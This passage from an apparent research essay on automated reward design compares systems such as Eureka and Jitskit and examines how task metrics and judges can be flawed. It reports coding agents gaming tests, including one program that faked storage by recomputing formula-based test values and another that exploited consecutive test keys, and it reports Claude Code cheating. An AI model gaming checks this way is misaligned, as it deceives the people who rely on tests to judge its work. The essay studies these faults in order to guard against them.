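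Eureka provides more controlled evidence for the same point. When Ma and colleagues removed the summary of individual reward components from the feedback and left only the task metric, the average normalized score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent. Feedback on individual components helps an agent that can read and reason about it. A policy trained with GRPO receives only the score, so extra measurements can affect its training only by changing the score.

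The Jitskit agents also exploited gaps in the tests. In one case, speed jumped about sixfold after a dozen rounds without progress. A human reviewer found that the program was not storing most of its data. The test values came from a formula, so the program saved a short code for each key and recalculated the value when a test read that key. Another program relied on the test keys being consecutive whole numbers and would have failed with most real data.

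The researchers were right to measure memory use, but they treated every amount up to the specified limit of 8 GB as equally good. The first workable program used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out within 30 seconds of testing. When the researchers added a requirement to leave some memory free, the agent left about 15 percent free.

Jitskit uses another agent to find such gaps. Every few rounds, the agent inspects the program for signs of cheating and writes new tests. The finished programs passed all the original and added tests and were faster than the best existing software in all 18 configurations, by up to 4.6 times. The coding agent Claude Code, used without Jitskit, either cheated or produced programs that were 1.3 to 5.4 times slower than Jitskit's. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the generated tests, because Jitskit also adds planning, memory and extra measurements.

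Chen and colleagues tried a partly generated evaluator on a production-scale model. They used audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a situation, talks to the model being tested and grades its behavior with a rubric for each problem. In earlier experiments, methods that did better on benchmarks also tended to do better in these audits. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and used the audit score to choose among more than 50 attempts. The best attempt reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

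That is more encouraging than the production result from April. However, the search had tried to raise the score on the same audit that produced the 65 percent, so a separate test would be more informative. Neither this experiment nor Jitskit directly compares generated graders with graders written by experts. To make that comparison, researchers could train copies of one model on each kind of grader, then test both copies on tasks that neither set of graders had influenced.

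### Errors in the task metric

Even when the reward design is automated, someone still has to choose the task metric. If that metric has the wrong shape, a successful search will find a reward that teaches the wrong behavior. Suppose a system like Eureka is designing a reward for the drug example, where the right dose is 10 and the maximum is 20. The table shows how three possible task metrics would score the doses learned from three candidate rewards.

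| Candidate reward | Dose learned | Metric: the dose | Metric: pass mark at 10 | Metric: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose | 20 | 20 | 1 | −100 |
| Minus the distance from 13 | 13 | 13 | 1 | −9 |
| Minus the distance from 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

If the metric is the dose itself, the system chooses the reward that leads to an overdose and discards the one that leads to the right dose. If the metric is a pass mark, all three rewards tie. Trying more candidates doesn't solve either problem, because the system judges rewards only by the metric.

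Defenders of automated design can answer that a metric for judging results is easier to write than a reward for training. The metric only has to evaluate finished policies, so it doesn't need to guide an untrained policy step by step. It can also use measurements that are too slow or resource-intensive to repeat throughout training.

The experiments suggest that a person can write a usable metric for a task without knowing how to write a reward that teaches it well. On AllegroHand, training directly on the task metric gave 0.03, but using the same metric to choose among generated rewards gave 24.04. On Lee and colleagues' tabletop tasks, rewarding only success produced a success rate of 0.17, compared with 0.90 for Reward Design Agent. In Hungry Thirsty, the task metric was a simple count of steps without hunger, yet more than half of the practitioners wrote rewards that failed to encode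 it in every layout.

These trials provide less support for the idea that such metrics are right. Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to compare two running humanoids. One had learned from the reward that did best in the original search, and the other from a reward revised in response to a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second humanoid, which ran a little more slowly but more steadily. In the package task, the success check treated throwing and pushing as equal. The metrics in both cases left out something people cared about. The capability pass mark in Chen and colleagues' study and the memory limit in Jitskit are closer to pure errors of shape, since both measured the right quantity but gave no reason to stay away from the limit.

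A task metric is usually optimized less heavily than a training reward, because training may adjust a policy over millions of steps, while the outer search compares perhaps dozens or hundreds of finished policies. A flaw in the metric affects the choice only if one of those policies exploits it. Comparing so few policies gives little protection if the flaw is easy to exploit. In the humanoid experiments, each run tried only eight rewards per round for five rounds, and Eureka's search still ended with a policy that threw the package.

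Replacing the metric with a judge that watches the behavior can catch some of these faults, but people still have to decide what counts as good behavior. In one of Sadikoglu and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to move sideways like a crab. A measure based on when its feet touched the ground scored a policy from Text2Reward, another automated system, at 65.2 percent and ROOT's at 47.7 percent. The video model used as a judge rated ROOT's policy higher, with an average of 4.44 compared with 2.72. An automated search could therefore choose a different reward depending on which of the two evaluations guided it.

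People can settle such cases by watching the best few policies, which takes far less work than writing a reward or judging every candidate. This works as long as they can tell good behavior from bad. Anthropic warns that automated researchers may eventually produce ideas that people find very hard to verify. Watching the best policies would then be a much weaker check.
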